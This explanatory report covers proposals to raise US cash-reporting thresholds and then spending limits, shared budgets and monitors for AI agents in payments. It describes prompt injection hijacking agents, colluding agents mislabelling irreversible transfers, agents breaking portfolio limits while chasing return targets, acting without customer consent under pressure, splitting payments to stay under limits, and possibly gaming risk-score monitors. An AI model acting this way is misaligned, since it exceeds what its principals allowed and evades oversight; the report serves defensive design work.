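The first is H.R. 1799, which Representative Barry Loudermilk introduced in March 2025. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would give the Treasury 180 days to make the change, then require it to adjust the amount for inflation every five years, to the nearest $500. At 3% inflation, the first adjustment would raise the amount to about $35,000. The bill would also raise the Form 8300 threshold for businesses such as car dealers to $30,000, and the SAR thresholds from $5,000 to $10,000 and from $2,000 to $3,000.

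The second is the STREAMLINE Act, which Senator John Kennedy introduced in October 2025. It contains the same main amounts. Congress.wiki's *STREAMLINE Act* notes that the bill would keep the Treasury's power to set lower thresholds in particular areas, as FinCEN has done near the Mexican border.

The House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 1799 and sent it to the full House in March 2026, while the Senate bill had not moved past its introduction by May. In July, Loudermilk, a Republican, and Darren Soto, a Democrat, proposed the new CTR and SAR thresholds as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to America's Credit Unions' *Supporting CTR/SAR modernizations, MBL relief in House NDAA*. It was one of more than 1,300 amendments that members filed.

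Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) reported that the House passed its defense bill on July 22. According to ASA's *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, the Senate was expected to take up its own version in the fall, and a vote on a compromise would probably come only after the November elections. Any change to the thresholds would have to survive those negotiations. Neither of the two separate bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

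The Treasury could also act without Congress, perhaps through the tenure-based increases that Bessent mentioned in September. According to Roland, Gacki had told lawmakers in July that the thresholds were under discussion "at the highest levels of Treasury leadership".

### Banks against investigators

The American Bankers Association argues that banks file one CTR a year for every 16 Americans, and that the work takes compliance staff away from real threats. It wants a threshold of at least $30,000. America's Credit Unions (2025) adds that a higher threshold would protect privacy, though it acknowledges that government officials raised concerns about this at a roundtable. Both groups represent institutions that would save money, but most of the think tanks and privacy groups that GAO interviewed, which file no CTRs, also supported an increase.

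The Senate sponsors say in *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025), a statement from Kennedy's office, that Congress has not updated the thresholds for CTRs and SARs in more than 50 years. This is misleading about SARs, which Congress authorized only in 1992, so the inflation argument for raising the SAR thresholds is much weaker.

Investigators mostly oppose a higher CTR threshold. GAO estimated that 76% of law enforcement agencies thought raising the threshold would make fighting crime harder, and 52% thought lowering it would help them. Officials at Homeland Security Investigations said that an increase could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew the threshold, as a structuring charge requires. The IRS's criminal investigators objected to GAO's suggestion that the threshold could rise without making CTRs less valuable. These agencies have an interest in the outcome,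 since they get the information and banks pay for most of it.

GAO's data support both sides. A threshold of $20,000 would have eliminated 65% of the CTRs filed in 2023, or about 13.6 million reports. But more than half of the reports that agencies opened that year were for $20,000 or less, because there are so many of them. A $30,000 threshold would eliminate even more of the reports filed and more of those that agencies opened. Some of the people in those reports would still appear in larger CTRs or in SARs, but GAO could not say how many investigations would suffer, because few agencies track what CTRs lead to. The IRS's criminal investigators do track this, and they counted about 35 cases a year that began with a CTR.

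There is more agreement about exempting ordinary businesses, which appear in about 60% of CTRs. Banks can already exempt some of these customers, but large and regional banks told GAO they rarely do so because an exemption takes more work and carries more risk than filing the reports. This is also defensive filing, since a bank can get into trouble for a wrong exemption but not for an unnecessary CTR. Officials at three federal agencies, including the IRS's criminal investigators, supported wider exemptions for low-risk businesses such as well-established restaurants and gas stations.

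Wider exemptions seem a better first step than a threshold of $30,000. They would remove many of the reports that investigators use least, while banks would still report a stranger who brings in $14,000. But they would also hide a restaurant that had laundered money steadily for years, so banks would still need to compare exempt businesses with similar ones.

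## Spending limits for AI agents, 2025 to 2026

An AI agent that shops for someone needs a way to pay and a limit on what it may spend. Because software can easily split payments, the limit has to cover the total as well as each payment.

*Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), an article by the law firm Freshfields, describes several ways for agents to pay. An agent can connect to a customer's bank account and start transfers from it. It can use a payment token, which replaces the card number, works only for that agent and has spending controls that the customer sets. Or the customer can put money in a separate wallet and let the agent spend it without asking.

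The wallet is the simplest cumulative budget. If it holds $200, the agent can't spend more than $200, however it divides the payments. But the customer has to set the money aside in advance, and a shop can't tell from the balance whether the agent was supposed to buy shoes. Some services ask the customer to confirm each purchase instead, but then the agent can't buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale unless the customer is available to confirm.

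### One purchase under AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. AP2 lets an agent buy things when the customer is not present. The agent carries a mandate, a signed record of what it may buy and within what limits. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for buying a pair of women's sneakers for up to $200.

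1. The customer tells the shopping agent what she wants. The agent drafts two open mandates, which set conditions but don't yet refer to a particular order. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable shoes and shop, and the payment mandate sets the $200 ceiling and names the payee.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in her wallet app, shows her both mandates. She approves them with a fingerprint, for example, and the trusted surface signs them. It must run on ordinary code, not an AI model. In the sample, the mandates expire after an hour.
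3. The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the shop sends it a signed description of the order.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for that exact order, using a key that the open mandates name. Each contains a hash of the order, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment, such as her digital wallet. The provider checks the signatures, the amount and the payee, then issues a payment token.
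6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks that the order is unchanged and that she allowed these shoes.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token is for this order and processes the payment. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

None of these companies has to trust the agent. AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires the checks to run in ordinary code even if the shop or the wallet uses AI. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which instructions in a web page or other text take over the agent that reads it. If the mandate allowed several kinds of shoes, a hijacked agent might choose the worst of them, but it could not pay $300 or send the money to another shop. A company that doesn't understand a condition must treat it as unmet, and the customer can then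 return to approve the order herself.

### A ceiling on each payment and a running total

Version 0.2 of AP2 also covers repeated purchases. In a mandate for weekly groceries, a ceiling of $200 on each payment prevents a single $900 order, but it permits $200 every week until the mandate expires. A maximum of 12 uses limits the total to $2,400. A budget of $1,000 is stricter still. Whoever checks it must add each new payment to all earlier payments under that mandate and refuse any that would take the total above $1,000. Unlike the total counted toward a card's velocity limit, this total does not fall over time.

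But the budget applies to only one mandate. A customer who signs one $1,000 mandate for groceries and another for clothes has authorised $2,000, and AP2 defines no limit across the two. AP2 also requires someone to keep the running total but does not say who. The credential provider is the natural choice, but if a mandate allows both a card from one provider and bank transfers through another, each provider might count only its own payments.

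A running total can also fail if the agent presents the same mandate to two shops before either payment is added to the total. For a single purchase, the agent must not present the mandate again unless a signed receipt shows that the earlier attempt failed. This rule relies on the agent to comply, though AP2 otherwise treats the agent as a possible attacker, so AP2 suggests putting ordinary code between the AI model and the signing key. Credential providers, card networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. Requiring at least one of them to reject these mandates would protect customers even if the agent's developer made a mistake.

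Limiting how many times an agent may use a permission can work better than limiting the amount. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a finance agent that has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved an alternative recipient for each payment but will change at most one. Suppose the payer changes the recipient of the 12-unit payment. To allow this, a cap on the total sent to alternative recipients must be at least 12. A hijacked agent could then send 12 units to the old recipient and the other three payments to their alternatives, so all 24 units would go to the wrong people. If the agent could use only one alternative, it could misdirect at most 16. In the researchers' tests, limiting the number of uses reduced the worst possible loss by about 3% to 17%.

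### Tokens that carry a ceiling but no total

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which is designed for agents that pass work to other agents. Each agent carries a signed token that lists its budget and the tools it may use. When it delegates a task, it adds a signed block that can reduce these permissions but not extend them. In one example, a coordinating agent with a budget of $5.00 gives a research agent $0.50, and the research agent gives a short-lived helper $0.10. The protocol does not keep a running total of spending.

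These budgets set a ceiling on each token, but whoever checks a token does not record what the agent has already spent. The research agent could therefore make ten purchases of $0.40 without failing a check. The coordinating agent could give $0.50 to each of twenty research agents, authorising $10 in total, because each amount is below its own $5.00 limit. An agent can add a record of its costs when it finishes, but by default nobody verifies the figure.

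Prakash leaves tracking total spending to the runtime, the software that runs the agents. This lets anyone with the right public key check a token in less than a thousandth of a second without contacting a central server, whereas a running total needs a shared record that every payment updates. But a developer who takes "budget" to mean a limit on total spending will get much less protection than expected. AIP blocked all 600 attacks in Prakash's security test, but none of the six attack types involved repeated spending below the ceiling.

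### A daily allowance over a week

Like the daily total for cash reports, an allowance that resets periodically limits only the rate of spending. If an owner wants an agent to spend at most $100 in a week but sets only a daily limit of $20, the agent can spend $140 that week without exceeding the daily limit.

The total can reach 8p. If the allowance resets at midnight and the permission runs from noon on Monday to noon the following Monday, the permission covers parts of eight days, so the agent can spend $160.

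*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested such permissions in crypto payments, where an agent asks the customer's wallet to sign them. The tests included 30 generated periodic permissions that could add up to more than the customer had approved. A check that simulated one payment accepted all 30, because a single payment was within the limit. A check that mainly compared addresses with an approved list also accepted all 30. A check of the displayed details and expiry date rejected all 30, but it accepted some other periodic permissions whose total was only slightly too high.

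An agent can also pay twice by accident. If it gets no reply to a payment, it may sign another, and both may go through if the first was only delayed. All 30 such pairs in the test passed all three checks. The agent need not be trying to evade the limit, so a purpose test like the one in the American structuring law would not help.

Before the wallet signs a permission, the researchers' checker, Closure, works out everything the permission could allow and compares it with the customer's mandate. It rejected all 1,680 test permissions that could break the customer's limits and accepted all 450 that could not. The researchers wrote both the checker and most of the attacks, which weakens this result, but a separate tool that devised its own attacks found no violations in a sample of the permissions Closure had accepted. A customer can avoid the 7p problem by setting both limits, such as $20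 a day and $100 in all.

### Dividing an allowance among sub-agents

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a software library that prevents agents from multiplying a budget by delegating. Suppose an agent with $100 gives part of its job to a sub-agent with an allowance of $30. The library deducts the $30 from the first agent's budget, leaving $70. The allowances and the remainder never add up to more than $100, however many sub-agents there are.

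If the software copied the allowance instead, an agent and its nine sub-agents would have ten budgets of $100 each. Together they could spend $1,000 while each stayed within its limit, which is the same problem that money mules create.

Small programming errors can undo this protection. Version 0.0.3 of Concordat accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent −$50 would have raised the first agent's budget from $100 to $150. The same version let agents continue after they had spent their dollar budget. Sikaroudi fixed both errors in version 0.0.4. Concordat also has no built-in prices for AI models, so their costs count against a dollar budget only if the developer reports them.

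If the money is divided in advance, a sub-agent that needs only $5 of its $30 leaves the other $25 unused unless the software returns it. A shared budget would avoid this, but every agent would have to check the same record before paying.

### Enforcing a budget and announcing it

In *APEX*, Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026) tested simple spending limits on paid requests for data. The server answered each request with a price of $10, and the client had to pay for a single-use pass and then repeat the request. The payment software refused any payment above $10 and any that would take the day's total above $100. The researchers used a script to send the requests, simulated the payments, and ran six scenarios with and without the limits.

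The limits reduced spending by 27.3%, from $550 to $400. All of the reduction came from two scenarios. A run of 20 ordinary requests cost $100 instead of $200, and a run of 15 requests designed to overspend cost $100 instead of $150. The percentage saved therefore depends on the budget the researchers chose, and a smaller budget would have saved more.

The average success rate for requests across the six scenarios was 52.8% with the limits and 66.7% without them. Two of the scenarios were attacks that were supposed to fail. Excluding those, the averages are 79% with the limits and 100% without them. The experiment confirms that the software stops at the limit, but the limit also blocked half of the ordinary requests.

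Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, measured how a budget affects the work of real AI agents. In 5,835 runs, agents tried to repair faulty computer programs. Their budgets were in tokens (here, the units of text that a model reads and writes) rather than money. The main test ran each of 136 tasks four times in every condition, with a budget of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

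The researchers included a sentence stating the budget in some agents' instructions. They gave others a placebo, an irrelevant sentence of similar length, to separate the effect of stating the budget from the effect of adding a sentence.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Budget announced but not enforced | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Budget enforced, no extra sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
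| Budget enforced, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Budget enforced and announced | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Enforcing the budget without giving agents an extra sentence lowered the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points and cut tokens per solved task to about a twelfth. Agents told their budget scored 2.8 points lower than agents given an irrelevant sentence instead. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6.2 points lower to 0.7 points higher, so announcing the budget may have had no effect, but a large benefit is unlikely. Agents told their budget scored 4.4 points higher than agents given no extra sentence, so announcing it would have seemed to help if the irrelevant sentence had not been tested.

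Telling agents their budget was also less effective than enforcing it. Agents that knew about the 1,532-token budget but faced no enforcement used an average of 9,281 tokens per run, about six times the budget. Sikaroudi found a similar weakness in airline service agents instructed to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. When simulated customers pressured them to hurry, agents using gpt-4.1 made changes without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks. They made no such changes when the software withheld the necessary tools until the customer agreed.

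The token results may not apply fully to shopping. Nabi and colleagues tested fairly small open models on short tasks. Models are also poor at estimating how many tokens they will use, while an agent can easily add up prices. A shopping agent also needs its limit to search for, say, shoes under $200. It makes sense to tell the agent its limit, but other software should enforce it.

### Fraud checks that mistake agents for thieves

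Freshfields points out that agents can legitimately make many payments within seconds, which velocity checks may wrongly flag as fraud. An agent booking a family holiday might pay an airline, a hotel, two railways and a museum in under a minute, even if the customer has never paid any of them before.

Freshfields suggests giving fraud software more information, such as the customer's original instruction and the agent's identity token and past transactions. A bank could then compare the payments with what the customer asked for, as well as with what she usually does. AP2 lets shops tell the card issuer that an agent is involved, and some payment platforms accept only registered agents.

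Banks should not exempt agents from velocity checks, though, because a hijacked agent still has a valid identity and thieves would have a reason to pose as agents. It would be better to let a verified agent make more payments per minute but keep a firm limit on their total value. If the customer had set a holiday budget of $3,000, the five bookings could go through together as long as their total cost stayed within it.

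Proof of identity is another difficulty, because an agent cannot provide a fingerprint. One workaround is a short-lived token showing that the customer has authenticated herself. But UK and EU rules do not explicitly cover authentication by anything other than a person, so firms may need to ask regulators whether a token is enough. If the agent could use the token to reset a running total that only the customer should reset, the total would give little protection.

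### Who pays when an agent overspends

In May 2026, Freshfields found no guidance on who bears the loss if an agent exceeds the customer's limit. It suggested that regulators might follow the UK's approach to authorised push payment fraud, where a fraudster persuades someone to send money. The victim's payment provider must usually refund the loss, up to £85,000, and the recipient's provider bears half the cost. Under a similar approach, if an agent with a £500 limit spent £2,000, the customer might get £1,500 back, with each provider paying £750.

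This comparison works better for an agent that a fraudster has hijacked than for one that makes a mistake. When the agent makes a mistake, the shop may have delivered real goods, and its payment provider may have had no reason to be suspicious. The customer's provider would also be paying for errors in software it did not write. Freshfields suggests that providers sign contracts with agent developers to share the risk.

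AP2's signed records could help settle who was at fault, although AP2 leaves the process for resolving disputes to others. If a credential provider issued a payment token for a $250 order under a $200 ceiling, the mandates would show that the provider had failed to apply the limit. Blame is harder to assign when an agent stays within every limit but buys something the customer did not want. The mandate is then evidence against the customer, because it shows that she authorised the purchase.

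## Limits on the combined actions of many agents

A payment mandate limits what one agent can spend under one permission, but a company might run fifty agents. If a price alert leads them all to buy at once, each purchase can be within its limit while the total far exceeds what the company can afford to lose.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated this situation and tested a cumulative budget that all the agents share. Each of the fifty agents buys supplies for one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company will risk losing at most $250,000 in a trading day.

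### Charging an action before it happens

A company rarely loses the whole price of an order, because it can often cancel the order or recover some of the money. The software therefore charges the likely unrecoverable loss from each order against the budget. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but sometimes much less. The software charges 52% of the value, and the actual loss exceeds that amount only one time in twenty.

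The software keeps separate ledgers for the agent, the workflow (the larger job that the agent is helping with) and the company. An action may go ahead only if every ledger satisfies

committed + reserved + c ≤ B

where c is the action's charge and B is that ledger's budget. Committed charges are for completed actions, and reserved charges are for approved actions still under way. The software checks all three ledgers and reserves the charge in a single step, so two agents can't both use the last of the budget.

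Suppose the alert leads every agent to order $50,000 of stock. Each order is within the agent's cap, but together they cost $2.5 million. At the average recovery rate, the company would lose $625,000, or 2.5 times its tolerance. Under the shared budget, each order carries a charge of $26,000, and the first nine bring the company's ledger to $234,000. The tenth would bring it to $260,000, so the software refuses that order, although one for $30,000 would still fit. The company can expect to lose about $112,500 on the nine orders.

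An agent gains nothing by splitting an order, because ten orders of $5,000 carry the same total charge as one of $50,000. It also can't lower the charge by choosing a different label for its action, because separate software identifies the type of action from the tool the agent is using and charges anything it can't identify at the highest matching rate.

### What the simulation found

During a simulated price alert, each agent became 100 times as likely to propose an order. With only per-order caps and per-agent rate limits, the company's losses exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, losses stayed within the tolerance in every run and averaged about 48% of it.

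In Mohammadi's test, per-order checks were enough for ten agents, but losses reached 9.7 times the $250,000 tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with a thousand. The last figure mostly reflects the test's setup, because losses grew in proportion to the number of agents while the tolerance stayed fixed. A company with a thousand purchasing agents would probably accept a larger loss, but it would still need some way to add up their orders, which per-order checks can't do.

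The budget's perfect record also follows partly from how the charges were set. They were about twice the average loss and came from the same probabilities that generated the losses. The result shows that the accounting works when the charges are set correctly.

The budget limited losses but also held up routine orders. It let through all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders during it. Once the agents had used up the budget, routine orders had to wait for the next window too. Doubling the budget allowed more orders, but losses then exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of runs.

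### Where the shared budget failed

Mohammadi also tested what happens when the charges are wrong.

| What went wrong | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Charges were half what they should have been | 32% |
| Colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| A shared cause cut recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, but the software raised charges after a short delay | 39% |

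The mislabelling result shows how much depends on the software that identifies each action. An agent that can label its own actions can make a large loss look small.

The shared cause is harder to prevent. Suppose the price spike is a false alarm and all fifty agents have bought goods nobody wants. If the company can recover only 25% of the value of the nine orders in the example, it loses $337,500, although its ledger shows $234,000. Each charge allowed for a loss on its own order but not for all the orders losing money together. Raising the charges during the alert helped only if the software detected the alert almost at once. With a delay of five time steps in an alert lasting fifty, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of ten was no better than leaving the charges unchanged.

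Resetting the budget also let 72% of an attacker's campaign through when the attacker spread it over three windows. Daily cash totals have the same weakness, because a depositor can spread deposits over several days. A single budget for the whole period did not solve this, because it either stopped work or made no difference.

### Agents that act alike

These failures matter more if agents tend to make the same choice at the same time. Mohammadi looked for evidence of this in 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents, τ-bench and AgentDojo. About 22% of the agents' tool calls had outside effects, such as payments, refunds or deletions.

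In τ-bench, different runs of the same task ended in the same outside action far more often than independent choices would explain. This is not very surprising, since a task usually has a right answer. The AgentDojo result is more worrying. Agents working on different tasks came across the same malicious instruction, planted in a shared resource, and on average 84% of them took the same outside action. For the least effective instruction, the figure was 48%.

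The data show how agents respond to the same text, but not how often a real company's agents all read the same text within minutes of one another. This probably happens fairly often when agents watch one supplier's prices or share one inbox.

### Judging an agent's whole path

A budget adds up the charges for actions regardless of their order, but sometimes the order causes the harm. An agent may be allowed to read a customer database and to send email, yet sending an external email just after reading the database could leak private data. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposed checking each action against the agent's path, which is everything it has done so far.

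Each rule gives the next action a probability of violation, π. One rule might score an outside email at 0 if the agent has touched no sensitive data and at 0.6 if it has read moderately sensitive files. The software then combines the scores from all m rules:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₘ)

If twenty rules each give an action a 3% chance of violation, v is about 46%, and the software might block the action even though its chance of violating any single rule is low. The formula is correct only if the violations are independent. If all twenty rules respond to the same fact, such as an unfamiliar email address, the true probability could be as low as 3%. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores can add up to an unwanted block, and acknowledge that current scores measure how serious a concern is and are not tested probabilities. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

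They would also limit the expected number of violations across all of a company's agents. If fifty agents are each finishing a task with a 1% chance of a violation, the expected number is 0.5, which is too high for a company that tolerates 0.1. Expected numbers can be added even when the violations share a cause. But the expected number is the same whether a company has one violation every other day or fifty on one day in a hundred, and the second may be much harder to survive.

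A different calculation estimates the chance of a violation within the next few steps. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, sorted agents' situations into five risk levels and measured how often agents moved between them. An agent at the "mild" level had a 13% chance of a violation on its next step, a 74% chance of staying at that level and a 13% chance of rising to "elevated", where the chance of a violation was 7% per step. The chance of a violation within two steps is therefore

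13% + 74% × 13% + 13% × 7% ≈ 24%

Within five steps it is 46%. A check that looked only at the next step would miss most of this risk.

The monitor detected 94.7% of the runs that ended in a violation and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. An AI model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%. However, all 100 communication tasks counted as violations, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks and hardly any of the technical ones. Flagging every communication and data-handling task from the start would have caught 97% of violations and wrongly flagged 12% of safe runs, so the monitor may have gained little from tracking the sequence of steps. It also could not read the emails, and some of the supposed leaks may have contained nothing private.

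*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) combines the risk scores of a run's steps into one score without assuming that the steps are independent. It then sets a cutoff using past runs whose steps were audited. Judging only the final answer could miss a dangerous step in a run that ends with a good answer.

### Harms that don't add up

Financial limits rely on the fact that amounts of money can be added together. Three deposits of $8,000 total $24,000, but harms from AI agents, such as a leaked medical file, a deleted database and an hour's outage, have no obvious total.

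In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried adding up risk scores instead. Their software samples several possible outcomes of an agent's next step, gives most weight to the worst, and blocks the step if its score exceeds what remains of a shared budget. On average, this reduced the success rate of attacks through the user's own prompt from 77% to 45%. The rate was much higher without the budget, which is unsurprising because the budget is what blocks the steps. A budget of about 20 worked best, but 20 has no meaning outside their scoring system. A manager therefore can't choose the budget by asking what loss the company could survive, as they could with a limit of $250,000.

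Even when losses are measured in money, the charges for individual actions can add up to less than the likely total loss. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $100. At the 95% confidence level that Mohammadi used, its charge is zero, because it loses nothing 96% of the time. An agent could take a thousand such actions without using any of its budget, and lose about $4,000. This is a known flaw in the risk measure, called value-at-risk in finance. Charging the average of the worst 5% of outcomes would fix it, since the charge for each action would then be $80.

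For other kinds of harm, a company can keep separate counts, such as the number of customer records disclosed or files deleted, as banks total cash for CTRs. Counts can't detect harm caused by the order of actions, so the company needs a rule about the sequence, much as banks use SARs to report patterns that the cash total misses. Reputational damage probably can't be counted usefully.

### Copies of the same agent

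Unless totals are counted across all the agents acting for the same principal, a limit on each agent is even easier to evade than a limit on each bank account, because copying an agent takes seconds, while recruiting a money mule takes time and trust.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a principal is allowed only one active helper agent, but four aliases each sign up for a free one. A spending limit would not prevent this because the helpers cost nothing. The paper's system traces every alias and helper back to whoever controls it and applies the limit there, so a new identity doesn't bring a new allowance. A refund also doesn't restore the allowance if the agent still has the access it bought.

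AI agents working in parallel already overspend shared budgets. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed cases in which AI agents overran their budgets. In 11 incidents in the catalogue, an agent gave work to several sub-agents at once and they drew on the same budget. In a test of this fault, the agents overspent in all 30 runs, but in none of 30 when the software let only one agent update the total at a time. Khan collected the cases from public complaints, so they don't show how common the problem is.

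An operator of AI agents, like the money transmitter in FinCEN's two-agent ruling, has the records to add up what all its agents do. But the presumption that companies with a common owner are independent would suit AI agents poorly, because one principal bears the losses of all its agents, however separately they work.

With a shared total, one runaway agent can use up everyone's budget. In Mohammadi's simulation, a rogue workflow reduced the work another workflow could complete to 48%. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the company's budget raised this to 89%, and the company's overall limit still held. Banks similarly nest limits when they cap each card on a joint account. Neither arrangement helps when fifty unrelated customers use the same kind of agent and all respond to one alert, because no principal has the total for all fifty.

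### Splitting work without meaning to evade anything

An agent may split a task into small steps as its normal way of working, so a rule that requires intent to evade, as the structuring offence does, would miss much of the risk.

In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a planner, an executor and a verifier a joint limit of 20 commands for one task. Each agent had good reasons for its commands, and none was a mistake, but the teams broke the limit in all five runs, using 57 to 72 commands. When the agents could see a live count, the median fell from 70 commands to 29, but they still broke the limit in four of five runs. They never broke it when the software refused the 21st command, or when it gave the executor and verifier fixed shares of 14 and 6 commands. The fixed shares also produced the best work, although five runs of one task with one model don't show which method is better in general.

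Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, found that an agent may refuse to break a rule on request but break it while pursuing a goal. They gave eight models a limit on how much of a risky asset a portfolio could hold. None broke the limit when a user asked them to. When the models had only a target for returns, two broke it in 92% and 94% of the cases where they acted, and two others did so more than 30% of the time. The eight did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

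A limit that applies regardless of purpose will stop some harmless work, since an agent may have good reasons to place many small orders. But refusing a 21st command is much less serious than convicting someone of structuring, and the operator can raise the limit if the work is worthwhile.

Knowing an agent's purpose still helps an operator decide how to respond. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested software on an agent's written plan to split a payment into three to stay under a limit. A scanner built to detect attempts to manipulate AI models scored the plan at 0, while an AI judge scored it at 0.95 out of 1. An operator that finds such a plan should investigate the agent, not just increase its budget. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent that could see its own risk scores might also learn to keep every step below the cutoff. Such an agent would not necessarily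 write down its plan.

### What an operator can record

A bank can see a customer's deposits but not the private conversations that explain them. A company that runs its own agents can record every command, file and message, along with any reasoning the agents write down. Limits on agents could therefore work better than limits on people in one respect, because the operator can add up actions across all its agents without waiting for someone to become suspicious.

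The records are less complete once an agent deals with other organisations. Srivastava and Paul divide the evidence about an agent's payment into five levels: the agent's reasoning, the payment request, the settlement, the seller and the principal. No single party sees all five. Even within one company, an agent that writes and runs its own program may take many actions that the log records as one.

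*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The company can see from its records what went wrong, but it still has to go through the marketplace's dispute process to undo the deal. It could have prevented this by rechecking the limit just before the agent committed to buy, as a card issuer does for every payment. In one of Heng's tests, agents acted on outdated information in all ten runs when the software checked only its standard rules, and in none when it also rechecked what the agents had read.

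Even when every payment is recorded, having people review them all may be too expensive. In Srivastava and Paul's data, the median payment was $0.007, while a human review cost about $1, or 143 times as much. Automated checks are cheaper, but seven detectors that each flagged 10% of honest traffic would together send 47% of it for review. When the researchers, who work for a company that sells agent payment services, limited the combined false alarms to about 6.5%, their software caught only 53% of payments split to stay under a limit, an estimate based on just 30 cases.

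Operators therefore have an advantage over banks within their own systems, but a much smaller one when their agents trade with strangers. In that case, they face the same problem as five banks that each hold one account in a money mule network. Detailed logs can also expose the private data that operators want to protect, so operators need to restrict who can read them.

### Stopping an action in time

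A CTR filed late can still help an investigator, but a report that an agent has deleted the only copy of a database does little to help the person who needed the data.

Mohammadi tested a circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once losses reached the company's tolerance. With instant information, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. With a delay equal to the length of the price alert, they reached 2.2 times, nearly as high as with no shared limit. Khan found the same weakness in common tools for limiting what agents spend on AI models, which often respond only after the agent has made the expensive request. The shared budget avoids this by reserving the charge before the agent makes the request.

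Blocking can also do harm. If the price spike is real, the company may lose money because its agents could not buy in time. The first nine agents to ask get the budget, even if the tenth needs parts to keep a factory running.

A company can reduce this harm by letting someone approve exceptions. In the simulation, a human authority with a limited number of approvals restored 93% of the orders after the alert and added $75,000 of risk. The software recorded these approvals separately, so the extra risk did not become part of the normal budget. This works only while a person has time to consider each request. If fifty agents each ask for approval within a minute, the reviewer may approve them all without reading them.

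Blocks are also unnecessary for actions that the company can easily undo. An agent can save a draft order or change a file that has a backup, and the operator can check the log later. For purchases between companies, a marketplace could allow a cooling-off period, which would make some irreversible deals reversible. A wire transfer to a stranger or the deletion of a last backup cannot be undone, so the software has to check the total before it lets the agent act.
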